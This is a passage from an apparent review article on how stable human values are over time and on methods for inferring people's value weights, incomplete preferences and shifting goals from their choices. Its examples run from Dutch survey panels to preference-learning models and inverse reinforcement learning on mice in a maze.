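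The effect of hunger is narrow, however. *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice* compared hungry and sated people on three kinds of choice: tasty or healthy food, less money now or more later, and selfish or generous ways of dividing money. Hunger changed only the food choices. That fits a change of goal much better than a change of values, because the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes values as transcending specific actions and situations. If hunger had made people care less about the future in general, they should also have become more impatient about money.

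*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between a value trait, which is how much something matters to a person in general, and a value state, which is how much it matters to them in what they are doing right now. Seven times a day for a week, the researchers asked 374 people what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them as they did it. The answers varied with the activity, since even a very kind person has few opportunities to be kind while filling in a tax form. To estimate someone's value traits, an observer therefore needs to see them in many different situations, not just many times in the same one.

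### Schwartz's circle of values

Most long-term research on value traits uses Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes ten basic values that people in all societies recognise. He arranges them in a circle according to the motives behind them, so that neighbours go well together and values on opposite sides conflict. The ten values fall into four groups:

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
| --- | --- | --- |
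| Self-transcendence | universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people close to one) | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |

Hedonism, the tenth value, sits between self-enhancement and openness to change. A person can care about both excitement and safety but can seldom pursue both in a single act. The theory also predicts that if security becomes more important to someone, conformity will tend to rise with it and stimulation will tend to fall.

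People rate nearly all of these values as at least somewhat important, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from each of their scores. The adjusted scores measure how much each value matters to a person relative to their other values. This is close to what a weight vector describes, although the scores come from questionnaires rather than choices.

### Twelve years of Dutch answers

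Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. For each of nine values (tradition was missing), they ranked people by how much they cared about it and calculated the correlation between rankings from different surveys. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank and 0 if earlier ranks don't help predict later ones. The average was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years.

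The correlation of 0.44 probably overstates how much people's values change. Most of the fall from a perfect 1 had already happened by the next survey, and it fell little further over the next ten years. Steady change would have kept lowering the correlation, whereas noise from careless or moody answers lowers it as much after one year as after twelve.

A simple model separates the two. Suppose that each score is a lasting value plus an error that is new every time. Then

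observed correlation = R × S

where R, the reliability, is the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from lasting values, and S is the correlation between the lasting values themselves at the two dates. R is the same for both intervals, so it cancels when we divide one correlation by the other:

S(12 years) / S(consecutive surveys) = 0.441 / 0.533 ≈ 0.83

If lasting values barely move between consecutive surveys, S for the shorter interval is about 1. The true correlation over twelve years is then about 0.83, and R is about 0.53, so nearly half of the variation in a single set of answers is noise or short-lived fluctuation. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.44 means that about 65 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of Dutch adults, ranked by how much they care about security, would be in the same order twelve years later, compared with about 81 per cent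 for a correlation of 0.83.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that lasting values hardly change between consecutive surveys. Relaxing this assumption makes little difference. If lasting values drift at a steady rate and the surveys are two years apart on average, the twelve-year figure comes to 0.80. The data fit this quite well, since the average correlation was 0.54 for surveys one year apart and 0.53 for those three years apart. The calculation also assumes that the surveys are equally noisy, which is plausible for adults who answer the same questions each time.

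It is less safe to assume that errors are new every time. If someone always reads "wisdom" in an odd way, the same error recurs in every survey and makes their values look more stable than they are. Some fluctuation also lasts longer than a mood. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites earlier studies in which the average correlation was 0.75 after six weeks but 0.56 after one or two years. The studies used different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some changes take months to appear. A panel with surveys a year or more apart cannot distinguish a priority that someone held for three months from a mistaken answer.

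The twelve-year correlation also differed between generations, at 0.47 for baby boomers (born between 1946 and 1964) and 0.34 for millennials (born from 1980 on). Millennials' average scores also changed the most. Younger people may answer less reliably, which could lower the correlation, but random errors largely cancel out in group averages. Security, self-direction, universalism and benevolence became more important to millennials, while stimulation and power became less important. Their estimated score for stimulation fell by more than half the gap between them and the oldest generation in 2008. The sample included only 106 millennials, so these estimates are less certain than those for the whole group.

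### Growing older or being born later

Leijen and colleagues concluded that young and old adults differ in values mainly because they belong to different generations. Their best example is hedonism, which mattered more to younger generations, though no generation came to care less about it over the twelve years. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same Dutch panel and found few differences between generations. In their analysis, people kept changing through adulthood and became more concerned with others, and universalism became more important at every age.

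The two teams used different samples. Leijen and colleagues kept only people who had answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of the original panel, and these were older and better educated than the rest. Smallenbroek and Stanciu included 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, and suggest that people with strong social values may be more willing to stay in a panel. They also built their value scales differently and accounted for the state of the economy. Their larger sample is a more trustworthy picture of the Dutch population, but no method can fully separate the effects of age, birth year and calendar year, because any two of them determine the third. Both teams agree that values change faster in young adults and that change slows with age.

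German data over longer periods support this. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years and used a 26-year survey of 19,566 people from the general population. All four groups of values changed up to about the age of 40. Self-transcendence and conservation rose and self-enhancement fell. The general survey is weaker evidence because its questions were not designed for Schwartz's theory. It measured conservation by how important people found a happy partnership and having children. A rise in that measure among people in their late twenties might mean that they had come to value tradition and security more, or only that they had a new goal because they had reached the age at which people try to start a family.

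Some of a person's values change more than others. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. Participants repeatedly chose the most and least important of five values, which prevented them from rating everything highly. The more important a value was to someone, the more stable it tended to be, whereas personality traits such as conscientiousness were about equally stable however strongly someone showed them. One explanation is that people act on their top values more often and so reinforce them. Another is that people answer more reliably about what they care about most, in which case some of the difference comes from measurement error. Under either explanation, an observer can extrapolate a person's strongest priorities with more confidence than their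 weaker ones.

Adolescents change more than adults. According to *Stability and change of basic personal values* (2025), correlations between late adolescents' values three years apart ranged from 0.30 for the freedom to decide one's own actions to 0.56 for obeying rules. It may be possible to predict which young people will change. *Value incoherence precedes value change* found that, among 7,126 children and adolescents, those whose values initially fitted the circle poorly, for example by rating opposing values highly, changed more later. Careless answers could explain part of this result, because they would also fit the circle poorly and differ the next time.

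### Wars, recessions and births

Slow average change could conceal sudden jumps in the lives of individuals. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies that measured values before and after an event or a period of time. The average change was 0.33 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small, but the results varied so much between studies that Pop and David warn against treating it as one general effect. For conservation values, the changes were:

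| Event | Change in standard deviations | Number of samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War or terrorism | 0.94 | 3 |
| Economic upheaval in the region | 0.79 | 2 |
| Passage of time alone | 0.46 | 7 |
| Education | 0.32 | 9 |
| Emigration | 0.22 | 4 |

People changed more with the passage of time alone than around education or emigration, so much of what looks like the effect of those events may be ordinary change with age. The figures for war and economic upheaval are much larger but come from five samples in total. The average changes are also positive for both self-transcendence and self-enhancement, which should move in opposite directions on Schwartz's circle. The figures therefore seem to reflect the size of the changes more than their direction, and measuring change this way includes some noise.

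Individual studies show more clearly which way values shift. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes a study of young Israelis during the 2006 war with Lebanon, who came to value security, tradition and power more, and benevolence, universalism and stimulation less. It also describes Finnish adolescents whose concern for security rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but soon returned to its earlier level. The Finnish result looks more like a goal that temporarily gained priority under threat than a change in values.

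Evidence from Covid-19 is mixed. An Australian study found that conservation values rose after the pandemic began, and a Polish one found that security and conformity rose but tradition did not. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* found no average change over 100 days, even as the outbreak grew worse. But the Italian researchers had no measurements from before the pandemic, so they would have missed any jump at the start.

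### Attitudes to risk

All these panels record what people say about their values. Economists have more often studied preferences through choices, and their longest record concerns risk. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. For some measures, people said how willing they were to take risks. For others, they reported how often they did risky things, such as smoking or drinking. The rest were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst.

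Their statistical model separates random error from real change much as the calculation for the Dutch panel does, but it also estimates how much of the lasting part can change and how quickly. Reliability was 0.61 for stated willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reported frequency and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks. For reported frequency, it ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking. All three kinds of measure showed a similar pattern of some real change alongside long-term stability. Stated willingness was most stable in middle age.

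When a behavioural task has low reliability, an observer who takes each session at face value can see large swings in preferences that are in fact fixed. If the reliability is 0.25, people's scores would correlate at only 0.25 from one session to the next even if their attitudes to risk never changed. If the errors are independent, averaging about five sessions would make the task as reliable as one set of answers about willingness to take risks.

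Bagaïni and colleagues also found that the three kinds of measure hardly agreed with one another, with average correlations of about 0.1 or less. Differences in reliability explained almost none of the variation in agreement, so more sessions of the same task would not solve this problem. The tasks and the questions may be measuring different things. Someone who worked out Ana's attitude to risk from the lottery tickets she bought would have little idea whether she would smoke or leave a secure job.

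## Can several value dimensions be recovered from choices?

Suppose Ana's values stay fixed, so that all her choices are evidence about the same weights. An observer who knows that she cares about pay and family time, and how each shift scores on both, can learn her weights by asking a few well-chosen questions. But if the observer also has to discover the dimensions, ordinary choices are not enough, because they show only how good each option is to her overall.

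### Narrowing down the weights

Write Ana's shifts as pairs of scores again, with pay first, and let w be her weight on pay. If she never makes mistakes, each choice gives an inequality:

| Ana takes | instead of | so that | which shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 1 + 2w > 3 − 2w | w is above 1/2 |
| (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 3 − 2w > 1 + w | w is below 2/3 |
| (3, 2) | (1, 1) | 2 + w > 1 | nothing about w |

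The last choice is uninformative because (3, 2) is better on both pay and family time, so anyone who likes both would choose it. The other two choices put w between 0.5 and 0.67. The best next question is one that would leave Ana torn if w were 7/12, the middle of that range. For example, we could ask whether she would give up 7 points of family time for 5 points of pay. Either answer halves the range, and ten questions chosen this way would narrow it to a width of less than 0.0002.

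With more dimensions, each choice rules out some possible weight vectors and leaves a flat-sided region called a polyhedron. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) applies this idea to choices between pairs of lotteries. It starts with a polyhedron that contains the person's true utility function and uses their answers to shrink it. A method that simply discards everything inconsistent with an answer can lose the true utility function after one careless answer.

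A noisy choice rule avoids this but introduces a new ambiguity. Suppose that Ana's two weights don't have to add up to one. Under the Boltzmann rule, her choices depend on each weight divided by the noise σ, so doubling both weights and σ leaves every probability unchanged. The overall size of the weights therefore has meaning only relative to the noise, and researchers fix it by convention, either by making the weights sum to one, as for Ana, or by setting σ to 1. The convention is harmless for predicting choices but matters when researchers compare people. If Ben chooses among the same shifts more erratically than Ana, he may care less about his shifts or he may be choosing less carefully, and researchers can't tell which from any record of choices.

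Once the weights sum to one, noise makes even the easy choice between (3, 2) and (1, 1) useful. That choice separates the two versions of Ana who looked identical when choosing between (3, 1) and (1, 3). With w = 0.7 and σ = 1, she would take (3, 2) 85 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent with w = 0.6 and σ = 0.5. How often she slips on the easy choice shows how noisy her choices are, and her weight then follows from the harder one.

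Recovering several value dimensions from choices generally requires options that differ in enough independent ways. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, argue that when this holds, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to the number of dimensions and to one over the square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. They tested their method on a simulated thermostat whose user gave energy saving a weight of 0.3 and comfort 0.7. Over 20 runs, the estimates averaged 0.232 and 0.768. Random errors should largely cancel in these averages, so part of the gap is probably systematic. In a separate comparison, the errors in the two weights added up to 0.136 on average, against 0.139 for ordinary logistic regression, the textbook method for yes-or-no outcomes. The method needs every option's energy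 and comfort scores in advance, so despite the paper's title, it learns the weights and not the rewards.

Even accurate weights are easy to misread, because they depend on the units of the scores and mean little unless those units are stated. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability. A short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway, even though it is slower and she gives efficiency the larger weight. Measuring travel time in units half as long would double the efficiency scores and halve their weight. The two weights would then be equal,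 but her choices would stay the same.

### Compromises that no weights can explain

A weighted sum can also be the wrong way to combine the dimensions. Suppose that Ana chooses among options that score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5) on two dimensions, and always takes the last. Neither of the others beats it on both dimensions, so her choice is reasonable. But with weights w and 1 − w, the totals are 4w, 4 − 4w and 1.5, and at least one of the first two is always 2 or more, so no weights select the compromise. A simple rule that does select it is to take the option whose lower score is highest, since the lower scores are 0, 0 and 1.5.

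Adding noise does not rescue the weighted sum. The Boltzmann rule gives the compromise a probability of

P = 1 / (1 + exp((4w − 1.5)/σ) + exp((2.5 − 4w)/σ))

The two exponents add up to 1/σ, which is positive, so the two exponential terms always add up to more than 2 and P is always less than one third. P approaches one third as σ grows. If a person takes the compromise a hundred times out of a hundred, an observer who fits this model will therefore conclude that she chooses at random, even though her choices are completely consistent.

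A weighted sum can't pick out the compromise because of where it lies. On a graph with pay on one axis and family time on the other, the straight line from (4, 0) to (0, 4) passes through (2, 2), and the compromise, at (1.5, 1.5), falls short of it. The Pareto front consists of the options that no other option beats on every dimension, and a weighted sum can pick out only those that don't fall short of a line between other options. If the compromise were (2.5, 2.5), any w between 0.375 and 0.625 would select it.

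If Ana can alternate, the problem may disappear. Spending half her weeks at (4, 0) and half at (0, 4) gives an average of (2, 2), which beats (1.5, 1.5) on both dimensions. When people care only about long-run averages and can mix options freely, weighted sums miss nothing important. But a parent who needs some time with the children every week would not accept having none every other week.

A curved rule can also explain the compromise. If Ana takes the square root of each score before weighting it, much as participants in the war dilemma seemed to do with lives, she picks the compromise whenever w is between about 0.39 and 0.61. From these three options, the observer can't tell whether she uses square roots or judges each option by its worse score. A choice between (4, 1) and (1.5, 1.4) would distinguish the two rules, because she would take (1.5, 1.4) if she goes by the worse score and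 (4, 1) if she weights the square roots equally. The observer therefore needs questions that test the form of the rule as well as questions that estimate the weights. Cherukuri and Lala acknowledge that their method does not cover non-linear or lexicographic preferences.

### Unknown dimensions and incomplete preferences

So far the observer has known that the dimensions were pay and family time. An observer who doesn't know this can't tell from these choices whether Ana is weighing two dimensions or one. A model that scores the two original shifts 2.4 and 1.6 on a single dimension, "how much Ana likes this shift", predicts her choices exactly as well as a model with a weight of 0.7 on pay. A single score can also replace any other rule, linear or not, that ends in one number. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this geometrically: a choice made under one set of weights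 constrains one combination of the dimensions and leaves all the other directions free. More choices by the same person under the same weights don't help, because they all constrain the same combination.

One approach is to notice when a person cannot choose. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that revealed preference theory cannot represent this, because it assumes completeness, meaning that a person either prefers one of any two options or finds them equally good. The paper also stresses that incomparability holds between options, not dimensions, so Ana can care about two very different things and still rank most shifts without difficulty.

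The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. Later work by Efe Ok, and by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok, showed how to represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. A person prefers an option only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose Ana has a range of weights on pay, from 0.4 to 0.6, instead of an exact weight. At 0.4, the shift (3, 1) scores 1.8 and (1, 3) scores 2.2, while at 0.6 the scores are reversed, so she can't rank the two. But she prefers (5, 1) to (1, 3), because (5, 1) scores 2.6 against 2.2 at 0.4 and 3.4 against 1.8 at 0.6. If her range were 0 to 1, she would prefer an option only when it was at least as good on both dimensions and better on one, which is called dominance.

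A small bonus can distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. If Ana found (3, 1) and (1, 3) equally good, raising the pay score of the first to 3.1 would make her prefer it. With a range of weights, the bonus doesn't create a clear preference, because (3.1, 1) still scores below (1, 3) when the weight on pay is 0.4 and above it when the weight is 0.6.

A forced choice hides this difference. If Ana must pick between (3, 1) and (1, 3) and picks each about half the time, a weighted sum with w = 0.5 fits her answers perfectly. The observer therefore records a tie and has no evidence that she was conflicted.

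*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) says that developers usually collect preference data for AI systems by forcing people to choose, and calls the procedure "flawed from the start". That goes too far, because forced answers are still informative about options that people can rank. But there is some evidence that forcing a choice makes answers worse. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues in which people who could postpone a decision chose more consistently than people who had to decide. A model with incomplete preferences explained their choices and postponements better than standard rational choice did. Earlier experiments by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found that people postpone more often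 when the options conflict more.

### Letting people answer "incomparable"

Drago and colleagues asked what an observer could learn if people comparing two options could give four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The last answer might only mean that the question was unclear, but Drago and colleagues assume that it reflects a real conflict between objectives, their term for value dimensions.

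In their model, each option has a separate utility on each objective, with the person's weights already included. Write δ for the list of differences between the first option's utilities and the second's. A sensible model should make "first is better" the most likely answer when the first option is far ahead on every objective, and "second is better" in the opposite case. "Equally good" should be most likely when there is no difference on any objective, and "incomparable" when each option is far ahead on something. Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model meets these requirements by giving each answer a score:

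| Answer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| First is better | half the sum of the differences in δ |
| Second is better | minus half that sum |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γ × √d × SD(δ) + β |

Here d is the number of objectives and SD(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences, which is large when the objectives disagree. α measures how readily the person says "equally good", β how readily they say "incomparable", and γ how sensitive they are to conflict. The model turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann rule. With one objective and only the first two answers allowed, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

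Suppose, for example, that Ana's scores are her utilities and that α is 1, β is 0 and γ is 0.5, which are the values Drago and colleagues gave the simulated expert in their own experiment. The rounded probabilities are:

| Answer | (3, 1) or (1, 3) | (3, 2) or (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First is better | 11% | 51% |
| Second is better | 11% | 3% |
| Equally good | 31% | 31% |
| Incomparable | 47% | 16% |

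If the two gaps in the first pair were three times as large, the share of "incomparable" answers would rise to 94 per cent. Forced choices would split evenly in both cases, so the extra answer shows how strong the conflict is.

This information can make the model harder to fit. Programs usually fit a model by adjusting its numbers to reduce a loss, here minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each observed answer. If the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, a program that keeps moving downhill will reach the best fit. Drago and colleagues proved that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements can have a loss that is convex in δ for all four answers.

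The proof considers pairs of options along a line that runs from extreme conflict one way, through no difference, to extreme conflict the other way. Once a convex curve starts to rise, it keeps rising at least as steeply, so a convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat throughout. At both ends of the line, "incomparable" must be the most likely of the four answers, so its probability there is above one quarter and its loss levels off. If the loss is convex, it must therefore be flat, so "incomparable" has the same probability, p, everywhere on the line.

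In the middle, "equally good" must be more likely than p, so p is below one half. At the ends, it must be less likely than p. Its loss can't level off at either end, because a convex loss that did so would make "equally good" at least as likely there as in the middle. Its probability must therefore fall to zero at both ends, leaving a total of 1 − p for the two preference answers. Each of these must stay below p there, so the other must stay above 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses therefore level off at both ends, and a convex loss that does so must be constant. Since p and the probabilities of both preference answers are constant, the probability of "equally good" is constant too. It must then be zero everywhere, which contradicts the requirement that "equally good" be the most likely answer in the middle.

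A program can settle on a fit that is better than similar fits but not the best overall. Drago and colleagues' guarantee for such fits includes an error that does not shrink with more data and grows with the share of "incomparable" answers. For two objectives, they showed how to find the best fit by solving a limited number of convex problems. Nobody has yet found an efficient method for three objectives.

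### What four answers can identify

Even a perfect fit does not fully determine the utilities. The model uses δ only through its sum and its spread, so any change to the utilities that preserves both will produce the same answers. The observer still learns the total value of each option, up to a constant. The number of objectives determines what else the observer learns.

With two objectives, the observer can recover both, except that their labels may be swapped and each may be shifted by a constant. The observer can therefore tell that there are two separate concerns, but not which one to call "pay". This result also requires the observer to know γ. Otherwise, someone with strongly opposed objectives and little sensitivity to conflict looks the same as someone with mildly opposed objectives and more sensitivity. If the observer assumes a γ twice its true value, each recovered objective will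 be three parts one true objective and one part the other.

With three objectives, there are infinitely many solutions even when γ is known. If the differences are plotted on a graph with one axis for each objective, rotating every point around the diagonal line where all three differences are equal changes neither their sum nor their spread. A half-turn, for example, takes the differences (5, 0.5, 0.5) to (−1, 3.5, 3.5). Both add up to 6 and have the same spread, so the model gives each of the four answers the same probability in both cases, even though the first option is better on every objective in the first case and the objectives conflict in the second.

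The ambiguity in this example comes partly from the model. A person who answered "incomparable" only when the objectives really conflicted would answer these two questions differently, and the observer could then rule out the half-turn. Drago and colleagues note that their conflict score measures how much the objectives differ in size rather than whether they point in opposite directions. They suspect that any model with four answers will reach a limit as the number of objectives grows, but they have not proved it.

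They illustrated the theory in a five-by-five grid, where a simulated expert who followed their model compared 5,000 pairs of routes in each of ten runs. With two objectives, reaching a target in one corner and staying near the top row, the program recovered the first almost exactly and the second up to a shift. When they added a third objective, keeping away from obstacles, the program wrongly assigned part of the penalty for being near an obstacle to the other two objectives, and gave the top-row objective a reward at the target. They gave the program the number of objectives in advance. Finding the smallest number that could explain a set of comparisons is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

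An assistant may not need to separate the objectives, because the option with the best total is the same whichever rotation the program has found. With two objectives, every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best under some weighting of the recovered objectives is also best under some weighting of the true ones. With three, this holds for weightings that are close to equal, but only approximately for lopsided ones. A program could therefore find good compromises for Ana without being able to identify the objectives it was balancing.

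### Asking for more than a choice

Other recent methods separate the dimensions by starting with more knowledge or by asking people for more:

| Method | What it needs at the start | What people provide | What it recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cherukuri and Lala | every option's score on every dimension | choices between pairs | weights |
| *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* | the features of every situation | behaviour of people with different priorities | weights for each type of person, and rules they all obey |
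| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | a list of named values | ratings of pairs on one value at a time, then behaviour | a score for each value, then each person's weights |
| Adikari and colleagues | a separate teacher for each objective | choices between pairs | a reward function for each teacher |
| Drago and colleagues | the number of objectives | one of four answers about each pair | totals, and objectives up to relabelling or rotation |

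Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from simulated people who follow the rule each method assumes. These tests can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often real people satisfy them.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask experts how much better one route is than another on a single value, such as sustainability. This removes the need to guess the dimensions, but it assumes that everyone understands sustainability in the same way. In a simulated version of Shanghai's road network, with 7,000 comparisons for each value, their program learned the scores for sustainability, comfort and efficiency almost perfectly. It did less well in a simulated fire, where the values were professionalism and saving lives at all costs, and the score of an action depended on the circumstances. Evacuating people, for example, can be unprofessional when the fire is fierce and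 the crew knows little about the building.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* uses differences between people. It sorts unlabelled records of behaviour into groups, estimates weights for each group, and looks for hard constraints, meaning places that nobody may enter. Unlike weights, constraints can represent a refusal to trade. In the test, ten routes came from a simulated walker that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks, and neither could cross water. The program correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary tiles that neither walker had happened to visit. This happened because closing off any unvisited tile leaves fewer possible routes, which makes the observed ones more probable. Only a threshold stops the program from closing off every unvisited tile. An observer of Ana could make the same mistake by concluding that she refuses night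 shifts when nobody has ever offered her one.

Adikari and colleagues give each objective its own teacher, so one might prefer a robot to run fast and another might prefer it to save energy. Their program learns a separate reward function from each teacher's choices. It also varies the weights slightly from question to question. This reveals more than one combination of the dimensions, but the teachers must be able to judge by weights that differ slightly from their own. The rank correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.945 for a simulated hopping robot, 0.710 for a running robot and 0.520 for a robot arm closing a drawer. Performance remained reasonable when the researchers reversed up to 15 per cent of the answers.

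Adikari and colleagues compared their program with one that pooled both teachers' answers into a single reward function. The pooled program made almost no progress. But the comparison favoured their own program, because they judged each method by the policy that best suited each teacher, and theirs had six policies while the pooled program had one. Compared with another method that also had six policies, their program covered the range of trade-offs clearly better in one of four environments and about equally well in the other three.

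In a small trial with real people, two of the researchers also acted as teachers, each answering 200 questions in under half an hour. One set of answers produced long, bounding strides and the other a low crouch, and the combined program found a gait in between. The program offers a set of policies and leaves each user to pick one. It does not work out how much either objective should count, so a single person who held both would still have to decide how to trade them off.

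## How can a goal that shifts be tracked from behaviour?

If a person's weights change partway through the record, the methods in the last section can produce an average that doesn't describe the person at any time. To track the change, an observer must infer from the same choices both what the goals are and when the person pursued each one.

Ana's record of three A shifts followed by three B shifts shows why it helps to allow for change. Suppose her weight on pay is always either 0.7 or 0.3, both are equally likely at the start, and the weight has a 10 per cent chance of switching between one choice and the next. The six choices then give a 75 per cent probability that her weight was 0.7 at the start and the same probability that it is 0.3 now. If she had alternated between A and B, ending on B, the probability that it is now 0.3 would be only 58 per cent. A method with fixed weights gives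 50 per cent in both cases. These results depend on the assumed rate of switching. At a rate of 50 per cent, only her latest choice would count, and the probability that her weight is now 0.3 would be 69 per cent for both records.

Researchers have modelled a changing reward function in two ways. In some models, several goals are active at once and their weights drift smoothly. In others, the person or animal pursues one goal at a time and switches abruptly to the next. Most of this work comes from neuroscience, where researchers study freely moving animals and have to infer their goals from behaviour.

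### A maze with thirsty mice

Four methods, each of which removes some limit of an earlier one, have been tested on the same recordings of mice in a maze. Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published the recordings in 2021. Ten thirsty mice roamed the dark maze for seven hours. It has 127 nodes, and at each one a mouse can stay, go left, go right or turn back. A port at one dead end gave water at most once every 90 seconds, and the entrance led back to the home port. Another ten mice, which were not thirsty, explored the maze without a water port. Nobody set the mice a task, so a method has to infer from their paths alone that some of them were looking for water, and when they stopped.

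Researchers usually fit a method to 80 per cent of the paths and score it on the probability it assigns to each move in the rest. The score, called the test log-likelihood, is the average logarithm of those probabilities. Perfect prediction would score zero, and guessing at random among four moves would score −1.39.

### Weights that drift

The first of the four methods, dynamic IRL, uses smooth drift. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe each goal by a goal map, which gives every place in the maze a fixed reward. A water map might have a high number at the port and low numbers elsewhere. The mouse's reward for being at place s at time t is a weighted sum of the maps:

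r(s, t) = α₁(t) u₁(s) + α₂(t) u₂(s) + …

Here u₁(s) is the number for that place on the first map, and α₁(t) is the weight on the first map at that time. From one step to the next, each weight moves by a small random amount:

α(t) = α(t − 1) + ε

ε comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and the curve's width sets how fast the weight can change. Thirst and tiredness build up slowly compared with the time a mouse takes to choose a turning, so it is sensible to assume that the weight changes little at each step. The maps also reduce the number of unknowns. A separate reward for each of 127 places at each of 20 steps would require 2,540 numbers, while two maps and their weights require 294.

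The program is given neither the maps nor the weights, so it starts with random ones and improves them. First it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the maps to make the recorded moves more probable under the Boltzmann rule, with a penalty on large rewards. Then it holds the maps fixed and adjusts the weights, with a penalty on sudden changes. It repeats the two steps until the fit stops improving. The researchers run it with different numbers of maps to see how many give the best predictions for paths not used in the fitting.

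Two maps were enough for the thirsty mice. One had a large reward at the water port and the other had a large reward at home. A third map only repeated the first. The weight on the water map started high and fell, and after about six seconds home became the more rewarding place. The mice that were not thirsty also had a home map, but their second map, which Ashwood and colleagues called "explore", had rewards at many places in the maze and a very low one at home. In both groups, dynamic IRL predicted new paths much better than methods with one fixed reward function.

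The method estimates a single curve for each weight, shared by all the paths, so the researchers first had to pick out about 200 trips that resembled one another. Because a shared curve averages over many trips, it can look smooth even if no mouse changed its goal smoothly. For example, if each mouse stopped searching for water abruptly, with a 20 per cent chance of doing so in any given second, 51 per cent of the mice would still be searching after three seconds, 26 per cent after six and 11 per cent after ten.

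### Goals that jump

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, which Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, looks for the jumps in each path separately. It gives each goal its own reward function and assumes that only one goal is active at a time. The chance of changing goals depends on the present goal and nothing else:

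P(next goal is j, given that the present goal is i) = Λ(i, j)

The calculation for Ana used the same kind of rule, with 0.9 for staying and 0.1 for switching. The observer in that example already knew the two possible weights and the switching rate, but the program here also has to learn the goals and the rates. It learns them by expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure for data with a hidden cause.

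In the expectation step, the program treats its current estimates as correct and calculates the probability that each goal was active at each move. This probability depends on how well the goal explains that move and the moves before and after it. If a mouse reaches the port and stays there, for example, the moves that led to the port become more likely to have been part of a search for water. In the maximisation step, the program uses these probabilities to improve its estimates. It sets Λ(i, j) to the expected number of changes from goal i to goal j, divided by the expected number of steps spent on goal i. For each goal, it also finds the reward function that best explains the moves, weighting each move by the probability that the goal was active at the time. The two steps alternate until the estimates converge.

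In the thirsty mice, the method found one goal that led straight to the water and another that led back to the entrance. A mouse that had started back to the entrance seldom returned to searching. Averaged over 200 trips, the probability of the water goal fell gradually, as expected if individual mice switch goals abruptly but at different times.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step describes these changes of goal better than a smooth curve, because their method predicted the mice's moves better than dynamic IRL did. But the comparison does not isolate the shape of the change, because the methods also differ in how they solve for rewards. Theirs can also reward each action in each place separately, while dynamic IRL assigns one reward per place. In a simulated test, their method predicted better even when both methods were limited to a single, unchanging goal. A statistical criterion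 that penalises extra parameters still favoured their method on the mouse data, so flexibility alone may not explain the result, but its better way of solving for rewards could.

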